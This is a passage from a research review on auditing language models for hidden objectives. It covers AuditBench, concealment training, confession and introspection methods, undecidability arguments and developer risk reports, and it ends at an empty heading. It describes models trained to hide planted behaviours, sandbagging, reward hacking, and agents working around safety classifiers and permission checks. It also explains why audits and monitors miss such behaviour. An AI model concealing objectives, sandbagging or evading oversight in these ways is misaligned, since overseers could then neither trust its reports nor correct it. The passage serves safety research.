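The copy concealed its objective better than the original model. Marks and colleagues had found two ways around the original's concealment training. When they made the original write the user's side of conversations, 1.2% of the conversations revealed information about the errors. When they made it continue plain text about an assistant's strange behaviour, 11.4% of the continuations did so. Both techniques worked on the copy before its concealment training, but almost never afterwards. Prefilling also failed, even when the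 questioner already knew the secret. Developers therefore can't count on prompts that exposed one model's hidden objective to work on a model better trained to conceal its own.

Although nobody had trained it on the documents, a sparse autoencoder still found a feature that was active both on them and where the model exploited errors, such as by giving needless decimal places or urging people to vote. In the original Llama, that feature had mainly responded to technical text, including chemistry, so an auditor might well have passed over it. The researchers ran no blind game and don't know whether the feature would have helped a team.

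### AuditBench

People can audit a model blind only once, so the same teams can't repeat a game like this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with a language model agent and the single target model with 56. These are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 planted behaviours. The four versions combine two ways of planting the behaviour with two ways of teaching the model to conceal it.

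To plant a behaviour, the researchers trained the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or, using SDF, on documents that described it. They then questioned the model aggressively, collected its confessions and rewrote them to remove the admission. One method trained the model to copy the rewritten answers. The other, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), also penalised the original confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this training, models confessed on about 9% of test prompts if they had learned the behaviour from conversations and on about 51% if they had learned it from documents. KTO cut these figures to about 1% and 2%.

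The investigator agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, can always set the target's instructions and chat with it. In most configurations the agent has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must give ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and it succeeds if another language model judges any of them right. It ran 16 times for each target and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools, which raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, were scaffolded versions of prefilling, having the target write the user's messages, and having it continue plain text. In a scaffolded version, another model writes up to 100 varied prompts and the agent receives all the answers at once. White-box tools did worse. The most useful of them, the activation oracle, helped mainly on targets that had learned from documents. A later method, which gets the models to report their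 own planted behaviours, has scored higher.

These rates are generous, since a run counts as a success even if nine of the agent's ten guesses are wrong. A developer auditing a real model would have to investigate all ten. Success also varied widely between targets. Across the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, but in only 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had KTO. On those harder targets, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

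The figures come from a corrected version of the benchmark. An error in the KTO data had taught some models to write the user's reply after finishing their own answer, and this happened in 20.3% of the transcripts sampled. The researchers retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The original figures were similar, at about 37% with chat alone and above 50% with the best tools. The error also shows that a model organism can have faults its makers did not intend. An agent that reports such a fault has found a real problem, but the benchmark counts the report as a wrong guess.

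### From evidence to a correct guess

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by checking whether the tools' output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test gave the agent little help. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often failed to use a good tool, or used it poorly. In two thirds of the runs where they could make the target continue plain text, they never did. Agents with the ordinary version of this tool succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed. Agents that could prefill the target's response often supplied an opening that the target would probably have written anyway.

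A tool can also mislead an agent. One tool gave the agent summaries of 50 conversations that Petri, an automated auditor, had with the target in invented scenarios. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents that could only chat with it, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Another tool steered the target towards honesty, which often made it admit to faults it didn't have. On the easiest group of targets, the Petri summaries lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

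Even good evidence didn't always lead agents to the right guess. One target faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another target grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

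Tools did help in some cases. One target gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Agents with chat alone rarely discovered this, since they had no reason to say they worked at Anthropic. One scaffolded tool made the target write the user's messages, and the target wrote messages in which users said they were from Anthropic. Agents with this tool succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the target and 14 of 16 on another. None of the white-box tools helped.

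Part of the gap comes from the agent rather than the tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that it may narrow as agents improve. A better agent might think to ask about programming tests. But it would still need evidence, and on the hardest targets most tools seem to have given the agent little it could use.

### Is a planted behaviour an objective?

In the auditing game, a team had to name one cause that connected dozens of behaviours, and the researchers had confirmed that cause by testing errors they had left out of training. In AuditBench, the agent only has to describe the behaviour. Its researchers checked that each model displayed its behaviour in new scenarios, but did not test whether the behaviour had a more general cause.

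Most of the 14 targets are best described as behaviours or biases, such as flattery, invented citations about AI safety, and scepticism towards laws on AI. A few sound more like objectives, such as a secret wish for users to become emotionally attached or a "secret loyalty" to Russia. But the loyalty consists of a subtle preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy. An auditor who finds this preference succeeds on AuditBench without learning whether the model would also act for Russia in other ways, for instance by leaving a weakness in code for a Western government.

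AuditBench's success rates therefore measure how often agents notice what a model does. Most of the evidence on how often they can explain that behavior comes from one objective in one game, where the training data contained the explanation.

### Do the results carry over to other models?

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training may make their targets easier to audit than models whose unwanted objectives arose on their own. Later studies have tested how much the method of planting an objective matters.

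For *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless behaviours in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They made 61 models using seven training methods, which they adjusted so that models with the same planted behaviour displayed it about equally often. Differences between those models should then reflect how the behaviour was planted more than how strong it was.

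The most realistic method altered part of the data in a normal stage of the model's training instead of adding a stage at the end. An investigator using an activation oracle identified the behaviour only 10.8% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% across all the directly trained models. With the oracle, the success rate was 16.3% on 96 models made by distillation, in which a new model learns from the answers of one that already has the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary model organisms are easier to interpret partly because their training data have an unnatural style, which a distilled model doesn't pick up.

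No simple rule predicted which models would be hard to audit. Mixing in unrelated training data, a common way of making organisms more realistic, clearly lowered the oracle's success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The ranking of training methods also changed between behaviours and between base models. The models had only about a billion parameters and trivial quirks, so the percentages are weak evidence about larger models. But a tool's score on organisms made in only one way is a poor guide to its general usefulness.

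A white-box tool may also appear to work when the model would have revealed the same thing to anyone who asked. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training 720 models to follow a hidden rule when making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation. An auditor saw ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

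When models had not learned to explain their decisions, the auditor was right 75.0% of the time from the ten decisions alone. Tools that estimate how much each fact affects the decision raised this to 77.9% and 79.7%. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing (which follows a computation through the network) and the logit lens (which translates a middle layer's activations into likely next words) gave no reliable benefit. When the auditor could ask the model for its reason, it was right 81.8% of the time if the model's explanations were truthful, better than with any tool that uses the model's internals, but 73.1% if they were false, slightly worse than without asking.

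The unsuccessful tools mostly detected which facts were in the prompt, whether or not the model used them. The search for goals inside a network faces the same problem, because a network can represent something without acting on it. A rule for buying cars is not an objective, but an auditor looking for a model's objective also has to find out what drives its decisions. Zhong and colleagues argue that their task is easier than a real audit, so tools that fail on it are unlikely to succeed on a harder one.

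That argument assumes that the test models were otherwise normal. *How to train your model organism* re-examined 80 of the 720 models and found that training had damaged them. They scored 85.7% as well as the original model on a test of chat quality, and a judge could easily tell their written reasoning from the original's. When the researchers retrained them with DPO, the logit lens improved most in the models that had regained most of their general ability. Damage to the models may therefore explain some of the tool's earlier failure. Among 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens also worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76).

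The paper then planted three medical biases in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients, and had an agent audit 163 versions. The agent's success depended heavily on the bias. Without white-box tools, it did best when the model's written reasoning mentioned the bias (correlation 0.79). Realism had no consistent effect. Models that kept more of their original medical accuracy revealed more about the race bias to a tool that reads activations. Models with better chat quality revealed less about a gender bias. These are correlations, so something else about the training may explain them.

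A natural objective could therefore be harder to find than AuditBench suggests, because it doesn't come from narrow training, or easier for some tools to find, because such training hasn't damaged the network. Nobody can convert a 58% success rate on planted behaviours into a detection rate for natural objectives, so we can't use it to judge how reassuring a clean audit would be. A closer test would use faults that nobody planted and that researchers later confirmed, such as OLMo 2's tendency to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction. Auditors who didn't know about the fault could receive the model and its training data, and the researchers who traced the fault to that data could mark their answers.

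## Can a model report its own objective?

The easiest way to audit a model is to ask it what objective it pursues. Its answer is useful only if it can describe its objective and does so honestly. Even an honest model may be unable to identify why it acts as it does.

### What models know without special training

Models can sometimes describe their own behavior without being trained to do so. For example, Betley and colleagues (2025), cited by Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) in *Spilling the Beans*, found that models that had learned to write insecure code could then say "The code I write is insecure". According to *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), this ability can emerge after very little training. Even the simplest kind of adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original network stays frozen, was enough to produce it.

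In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models learned to make choices for fictitious characters according to hidden preferences. After enough training, some could report those preferences accurately. The parts of the network that drove choices and the parts that drove reports were more alike in these models than in models that reported inaccurately. This similarity might help investigators tell real self-knowledge from plausible invention, though the evidence comes from a narrow setting.

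In these studies, researchers had just trained the behaviour into the models. Models seem to know much less about their ordinary behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict how they would behave in nine evaluations. For example, a model had to estimate, subject by subject, how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user disagreed. The correlation between the models' predictions and their behaviour was only 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well, at 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better, at 0.35. Models also predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

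The result shows that a model's self-description can be accurate just because it fits most AI assistants, so an investigator should check whether other models would give the same answer. It doesn't refute Betley and colleagues, because a model could know that it writes insecure code and still fail at these finer predictions.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) made this comparison for the Llama 3.3 70B version of the auditing game's model, which had learned to exploit errors in reward models. They asked this model and the ordinary Llama 22 yes-or-no questions. The ordinary model falsely confessed on four, including "Do you have a hidden objective?" The trained model also answered yes to that question, but it answered no to "Do you have a secret objective?" and yes when asked if it had a secret objective to take over the world. On questions about its real objective, the trained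 model gave eight false denials and three admissions. The ordinary model also made two of those admissions.

Much of the research on self-report uses Llama 3.3 70B, which may be an unusually poor subject. When asked about four of the AuditBench behaviours, the ordinary Llama falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

Lie detectors could in principle catch false denials. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 13 models trained to deny something that their written reasoning showed they knew. The three that used activations or token probabilities had median accuracies of 50% to 65%, where guessing would score 50%. The fourth, a language model that read the written reasoning, reached 82%, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used the same reasoning to confirm what the models believed.

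### Training models to admit things

Developers can also train a model to be more honest when questioned. Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 this way on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half of them the model gave a wrong answer. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly.

They tested the model on four long tasks unrelated to school facts. In each, the system prompt gave the model an objective and told it to keep that objective secret. For example, while booking travel for a group, it had to choose American Airlines even though other flights were much cheaper. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective. The retrained model almost always admitted it, and almost never confessed when it had none. Further questions drew out 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none from the original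 model. In three of the four tasks, this held even when the prompt supplied an innocent objective to offer as a cover story.

The training changed what the model admitted, but the model pursued its hidden objectives as successfully as before. When the researchers trained it only on the admissions, and not on giving the wrong answers, it revealed no details of those objectives. Training on the wrong answers also made the model less likely to obey the system prompt over a conflicting request from the user, which it did 61% of the time, down from 72%. The order to keep the secret was also in the system prompt, so some of the confessions may reflect disobedience more than honesty. Li and colleagues think disobedience contributed but was probably not the main cause.

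A more important limitation is that the model's hidden objective was written in its prompt, so the model only had to be willing to repeat it. A model cannot look up an objective it learned in training, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to such objectives.

### A separate output for confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that applies to behaviour that no prompt specified. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a user, it receives a system message requesting a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that admits to cheating keeps the reward it got by cheating.

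In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. That percentage is of all cases, including those with no violation, so the share of violations that went unreported would be higher.

Barak, Wu and colleagues explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026) why a model that can fool one grader might still be honest with another. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so tricking the grader earns more reward on average. Once the model has cheated, it can easily explain how in its confession, and a grader can easily check the explanation. An honest confession then earns more reward on average than a dishonest one, provided the grader accepts honest confessions more than half the time.

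OpenAI tested this with a grader that was bad at counting words. The task was to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" and "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the grader increasingly accepted them. The same grader scored the model's confessions, but they became more honest, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure.

This argument is weaker for objectives than for actions. A grader can count the words in a sentence, but it can't check a model's account of why it miscounted in the same way. In one test by Barak and colleagues, the model learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, and its confessions seemed to get worse with training. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the threshold.

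It is also unclear how well confessions would work on a model that deliberately conceals something. OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, for instance about ambiguous instructions. That is reassuring about GPT-5 Thinking, but it means the tests included little deliberate concealment. Barak and colleagues add that a model might answer honestly and still not reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

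### Introspection adapters

Confession training rewards honest reports about one answer at a time. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, train models to describe their general behaviour, using copies whose behaviour the researchers already know. The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune many copies of one base model, here usually Llama 3.3 70B, each with its own planted behaviour. The researchers made 682 copies in eight categories. One copy adds mistakes when asked to correct spelling, another always chooses the cheapest home, and another plays down fire risks.
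2. Pair general questions, such as whether the model does anything unusual for certain prompts, with a correct first-person description of each copy's behaviour.
3. Train a single adapter that works with every copy. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a copy, with the adapter attached, gives to its own correct description, averaged over copies and questions. Training changes only the adapter.
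4. Train the adapter to prefer accurate reports to invented ones. It writes reports for copies it has not seen, and a language model scores their accuracy from 1 to 10. DPO then favours reports that score at least 7 over reports that score at least 2 points lower. It also favours each copy's true description over descriptions of unrelated behaviours.

Every copy uses the same adapter, so the adapter has to make each copy's answer depend on what is different about that copy, and can't just memorise one description. At test time, the researchers attach the adapter to a new model made from the same base and ask the same kind of question.

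The adapter seems to bring out knowledge that the models already have. In a 14-billion-parameter model, a minimal adapter in a single layer did 68.9% as well as a full one. Larger models also benefited more. With an adapter, accuracy on new copies rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion, while accuracy without one stayed below 10% at every size.

On AuditBench, the investigator agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter and 53% with the next best tool. This lead may not be real, because it is small and older tools reached 58.0% in the corrected version of the benchmark. More impressively, the adapter got at least one correct description from 50 of the 56 models, all of which had been trained to conceal their behaviour.

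Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on two models from an auditing game run by the UK's AI Security Institute. These models sandbag, meaning they deliberately perform below their ability, and ten other methods had failed to detect this reliably. With the adapter attached, 33.0% of the two models' answers claimed some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. One such claim therefore only roughly doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging, so an investigator would have to compare rates over many answers. The answers also did not correctly describe how these two models sandbagged.

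### Sixteen behaviours but no aim

In the most revealing test, Shenoy and colleagues asked the Llama version of the auditing game's model 100 general questions. The model reported 16 of its 52 odd behaviours with the adapter, compared with 2 without it. Training had never directly taught one of the 16. But the model never reported that it was trying to get high scores from reward models.

An auditor with only these reports would know about the chocolate in the recipes and similar oddities but not what connects them, and so could not predict what the model would do in new situations.

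The model may have been unable to describe its objective, or the adapter may have learned to report only behaviours. The second seems more likely, because the adapter's training rewarded it for naming one behaviour per copy and never for explaining what several behaviours had in common.

Results from another method also favour it. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter to act as an "honest persona" for the same Llama model. The adapter is off while the model answers a user and on while the model reviews that answer. The persona correctly judged whether an answer exploited a reward model error 96% of the time, even when its training contained no examples of reward hacking. The ordinary Llama was right about the same answers 72.2% of the time.

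The persona's written reviews gave more detail than this verdict. In one, it wrote that the model had included a country's population "because my reward model favors responses that mention country populations parenthetically". When Dietz and colleagues turned on the persona in an empty conversation and told it to talk about itself, it often admitted to having reward model biases and listed some. They don't report a rate, so we can't compare this result directly with the introspection adapter's. Still, the persona could describe something close to the objective, so the information was available in the network.

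One remedy would be to train an introspection adapter on copies of the model, each with many behaviours that serve a single aim, and to use that aim as the correct answer. Researchers would first have to confirm that each copy had the intended aim, as Marks and colleagues did for the auditing game. Otherwise the adapter would learn to give whatever explanation the researchers had assumed.

### False reports and the shared base

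Introspection adapters often report behaviours that a model doesn't have. When Shenoy and colleagues attached theirs to the unmodified base model, many of the behaviours it reported came from the adapter's training set. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested introspection adapters on seven planted behaviours and found that they missed some entirely and consistently reported wrong behaviours instead. Kutsyk and Zieliński's own adapter detected all seven and gave about half as many false reports, but it needs the data used to fine-tune the model.

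An introspection adapter also works only on models that share its base. Making hundreds of copies is expensive, but once the adapter exists, a developer can quickly check many new versions of the same model. The method is therefore more useful to a company that lets customers fine-tune its model than to one that wants to know what objective its original training produced.

Shenoy and colleagues tested whether an adapter can report behaviour that was already in the base model. They took models that had one of two AuditBench behaviours and trained new adapters on copies of them. The adapters reported these behaviours in 8% to 10% of answers, compared with 22% to 26% when the same behaviours were added by later fine-tuning. Without an adapter, the models never reported them. Even 8% to 10% is surprising, because every copy had the behaviour and nothing in the adapter's training marked it as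 unusual. These lower figures are also the more relevant ones, because an objective that arose during a model's main training would be in the base too.

Real fine-tuning can also have effects that nobody intended. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez et al., 2026) measured whether 213 publicly available fine-tuned models had become more or less willing than their base models to help with 13 kinds of harmful request. Adapters trained to report these changes also worked on new models and new kinds of request. This is closer to a real audit, but the reports still describe only behaviour, not the reasons for it.

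### Questioning a student of the model

If a model has learned to conceal something, an auditor could question a different model that learned from it. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, used 14 AuditBench models as teachers. They trained ordinary copies of Llama 3.3 70B on each teacher's answers to everyday requests, then asked both teachers and students about themselves. Across three system prompts, the teachers confessed to their planted behaviour in 4%, 7% and 22% of answers on average, and the students in 16%, 40% and 65%. The student figures are the highest reached at any point in training. Under the prompt that drew the most confessions, an auditor who had not been told the behaviour could identify at least its topic from three answers in 78% of attempts with students and 38% with teachers.

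Students that learned from a teacher with no planted behaviour rarely confessed to most of the 14 behaviours, so the method doesn't produce confessions regardless of what the teacher was trained to do. Removing every answer that displayed the planted behaviour made no significant difference, which suggests that the students could learn about it from traces in the teacher's other answers. The students apparently learned about the behaviour more readily than they learned to hide it. In some cases, confessions became common and then declined as training went on, perhaps because the students were also starting to learn to hide the behaviour.

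The method worked much worse when the student was a smaller Llama model with a different base. That student confessed in 18% of answers, compared with 65% for the main students. The method also did badly with teachers whose concealment training had used KTO. These teachers confessed in 0.3% of answers and their students in 7%.

Prasanna and colleagues offer two explanations for the KTO result. The students may have learned the stronger concealment along with the behaviour, or KTO may have damaged the teachers' knowledge of their own behaviour. They think the second is more likely, partly because of a test in which they made the teachers begin a confession and applied a natural-language autoencoder. Its output named the behaviour only 5% to 6% of the time in the teachers trained with KTO, compared with 32% to 41% in the other teachers. If the second explanation is right, a model could keep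 a behaviour after losing the ability to describe it, and training it to be honest would not restore that ability.

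## Can inspection verify the intended objective?

A model that confesses nothing may have nothing to confess, may be hiding something, or may be unable to describe what it does. Other methods leave a similar doubt when they find nothing, so it matters exactly what auditors claim. One well-tested finding can be enough to support a claim that a model has a bad objective. If auditors say they looked for a bad objective and found none, they are only describing their audit. If they say the model has none, their claim covers everything it might do, including in situations nobody tested. To verify that a model has the objective its makers intended, auditors would have to establish at least that it has no bad one.

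### What is a clean audit worth?

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a bad objective, and an audit finds nothing. The audit detects 59% of bad objectives and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would have a bad objective. The audit would miss 41 of those and pass all 900 good models, so 41 of the 941 models that passed, or about 4.4%, would have a bad objective. If the audit detected only 10% of bad objectives, it would miss 90, and 90 of the 990 models that passed, or about 9.1%, would have one. Passing that audit would barely lower the developer's initial estimate of 10%.

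If p is the probability of a bad objective before the audit and d is the chance that the audit detects one, the probability of a bad objective after a clean audit is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd). To lower that probability from 10% to 0.1%, the audit would have to detect about 99.1% of bad objectives.

False alarms also make the audit's positive findings less reliable. If the audit also flagged 20% of the good models, it would flag 180 of them along with the 59 bad ones, so only about a quarter of its flags would be right.

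The 59% is the success rate of AuditBench's investigator agent with an introspection adapter, but it can't simply be used as d, because it was measured on planted behaviours and scored generously. The calculation needs an average detection rate over the bad objectives the new model might really have, weighted by how likely each one is, and nobody has a sample of those objectives. Even a correct average could mislead, because a well-hidden objective may be both harder to find and more dangerous than the rest. The detection rate can also fall if developers retrain a model until it passes their audit, because the faults that remain will tend to be ones the audit misses.

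### Why an objective can escape inspection

Some objectives may affect behaviour only in rare circumstances. If one task in 100,000 triggers the behaviour, 10,000 randomly chosen test tasks have only about a 10% chance of including one. Auditors can do better by searching for triggers, but then the result depends on how they search. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) warn that a low rate of misbehaviour for one model may only mean that they did not find the version of the scenario most likely to provoke it. They also ran each scenario only 20 times per model, and a model that misbehaves 10% of the time would have about a 12% chance of never misbehaving in those runs.

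A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 said significantly more often than earlier models that it suspected it was being evaluated. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs in which the model voiced no such suspicion, but they say this is "far from enough" to rule out subtler forms of recognition.

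Recognition matters most when a model has something to hide. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides an objective during evaluation leaves the same behavioural record as one that never had it.

An auditor can look for a secret loyalty because it is easy to describe. Other objectives are hard to find because nobody can state them briefly. The mixture of narrow drives that Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge may have no description much shorter than a list of what the model does. The intended objective is also hard to state. Developers want a model to be helpful, honest and many other things, and they have no complete standard to compare the model with. They can check particular requirements, such as whether the model admits mistakes, but passing every check on a list would not show that the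 list was complete.

Finally, an inspection's results apply only to the network that auditors inspected. Further training can change the network's objective, so developers would have to repeat the inspection or show that the training left the objective intact. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes a similar point about studies that trace a model's refusals to particular internal features. Such findings can suggest what to test in another version of the model, but they do not certify that the other version is safe.

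### What undecidability rules out

Some researchers argue from Rice's theorem (1953) that verification is impossible in principle. According to the theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Behaviour here means the output, if any, that a program gives for each input.

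If an inspector could tell whether any given program would ever produce a forbidden answer, it could also tell whether any program M finishes on any input i. It would only need to inspect a new program that runs M on i without showing the result, then gives a forbidden answer if M finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program finishes, so no such inspector can exist.

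*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to AI systems. It also describes a program that contains a copy of the inspector, runs that copy on the program's own code, and does the opposite of what the copy predicts.

The theorem rules out an inspector that is right about every program, but it still allows a proof that one particular program is safe, or an inspector that handles a restricted class of programs and answers "don't know" for the rest. Melo and colleagues note that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations and then stops. If its inputs also have a fixed size, an inspector could in principle check every one. The question is then decidable, but checking every input is impractical because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. An agent that runs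 a network in a loop might never stop, but a limit on the number of steps makes the question decidable again.

Melo and colleagues recommend building systems that are safe by design. In their simplest example, a judge program checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one, so the whole system provably never gives an output that the judge rejects. This guarantee is only as good as the judge. It also holds whatever objective the underlying network pursues, so it doesn't reveal what that objective is.

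*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) goes further and concludes that every non-trivial alignment property of a sufficiently general system is undecidable. It adds, from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, that a system may be safe even if this can't be proved within a given formal framework. But undecidability applies to a whole class of programs. A single fixed system either has the property or doesn't, and someone may be able to prove which. Similarly, Gödel's theorem shows that some true statements can't be proved within a given framework, but the statement that a particular system is safe may not be one of them.

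The paper also acknowledges that Rice's theorem covers only input-output behaviour, which it considers the relevant kind of property for safety. The theorem doesn't settle whether a network contains a mesa-objective, because two networks can give the same outputs by different computations. However, some questions about a program's internal workings are undecidable too, such as whether it will ever run a particular line of code.

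*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues, more defensibly, that computational limits make a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended use unlikely, but some restricted systems and properties may still be easy to verify. For today's models, the larger obstacles are the number of possible inputs and the lack of an exact statement to prove.

### What developers conclude from the evidence

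Developers currently publish arguments about risk rather than proofs. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) considers whether misaligned actions by the company's models might contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and judges the risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) bases its argument on more than audits. It first gives reasons to expect little misalignment, including experience with earlier models and the incentives in training. It then uses an alignment assessment to argue that there are no dangerous coherent misaligned goals and only limited, context-dependent misalignment. In a separate report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals" or was good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence.

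This claim is narrower than the claim that the model has the intended objective. It would also be true of a model with harmless quirks or several conflicting drives. It depends on the model's abilities too, because the same audit results would be weaker evidence if the model were better at deception.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the Opus 4.6 report and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It would also have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is good evidence about immediate danger but weaker evidence about the model's objective, because a model waiting for a better opportunity would also cause no incidents.

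Testing can miss serious problems, as it did with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the model's system card, staff tested the model for 24 hours before its internal release. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but they did not catch the most concerning behaviours, which emerged later. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had in rare cases covered up what they did. The company rated the risk as very low, but higher than for previous models.

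By September 2026, when Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two releases of one underlying model, the rating had risen to "low". The alignment assessment in that card drew on many of the methods described so far:

- monitoring of the model's use inside the company
- a review of training data for reasoning about graders, reward hacking and lying
- an automated audit of behaviour, with a discussion of its possible blind spots
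- tests of honesty
- white-box analyses
- checks for sandbagging
- tests of how well the model could evade monitoring.

The monitoring detected the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and occasionally launching other agents with permission checks turned off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic described these actions as "aimed at completing the user's task rather than pursuing any independent goal", but a count of incidents alone cannot support a claim about motive. The monitoring found no sandbagging, overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception.

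The card also gives reasons to doubt such results. The model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. In one set of tests, it completed hidden tasks undetected in 22% of attempts with reasoning off and 13.9% with reasoning on. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 15% of attempts in both conditions, though against an older monitor. Anthropic concluded that the new model was not significantly more capable of undermining current oversight than Mythos Preview was at its release.

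Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low" in August, after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations came to light, not as a result of this assessment. It did so even though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". This was reasonable, because incidents that a developer did not foresee are evidence about how far to trust its methods, even if they don't refute any particular step in its argument.

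### What should these reports contain?

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) propose a common standard in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, under which a developer should argue that a model is acceptably safe by considering its means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. They expect arguments that a model lacks the means to weaken as models improve, so arguments about motive will eventually matter most, although motive is hard to measure.

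Evidence about motive would include tests that seem to give the model an unmonitored chance to misbehave, cases of reward hacking, studies of the model's internals, and a log that deliberately includes even mildly suspicious behaviour. If another company's model has behaved very badly, the developer should explain why it doesn't expect the same from its own.

Delaney and colleagues also want each report to present the strongest counterarguments to its conclusion, put bounds on its uncertainty where possible, explain why any kind of evidence was left out, and describe its methods in enough detail for others to repeat them. They say the developer should update the report within 14 days if a change to the model undermines the argument. These rules would make reports easier to challenge, but the reports would still lack a detection rate. Auditors could come closer to providing one by stating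 which kinds of objective their audit would probably have found, and how they know.

Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial in which outsiders check evidence from a model's internals. The developer would make a claim that a verifier can test, such as that the model reliably refuses detailed help with biological weapons. Besides refusal rates, it would supply three things:

- a linear probe that predicts from the model's activations whether a prompt calls for refusal
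- a patching experiment that identifies the parts of the network on which refusal depends
- a comparison showing that this mechanism appeared during safety training.

The verifier would try to reproduce each result in a secure computing environment, judge it against thresholds set in advance, and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. Seth and Sankarapu think this is feasible now for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not for the largest ones. A more basic difficulty is that refusing a request is a behaviour, not an objective. The trial excludes claims that a verifier can't test directly, and "this model has no hidden objective" seems to be one of them. The trial could therefore succeed completely without addressing the problem that motivates the paper.

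### Behavioural tests or evidence from internals?

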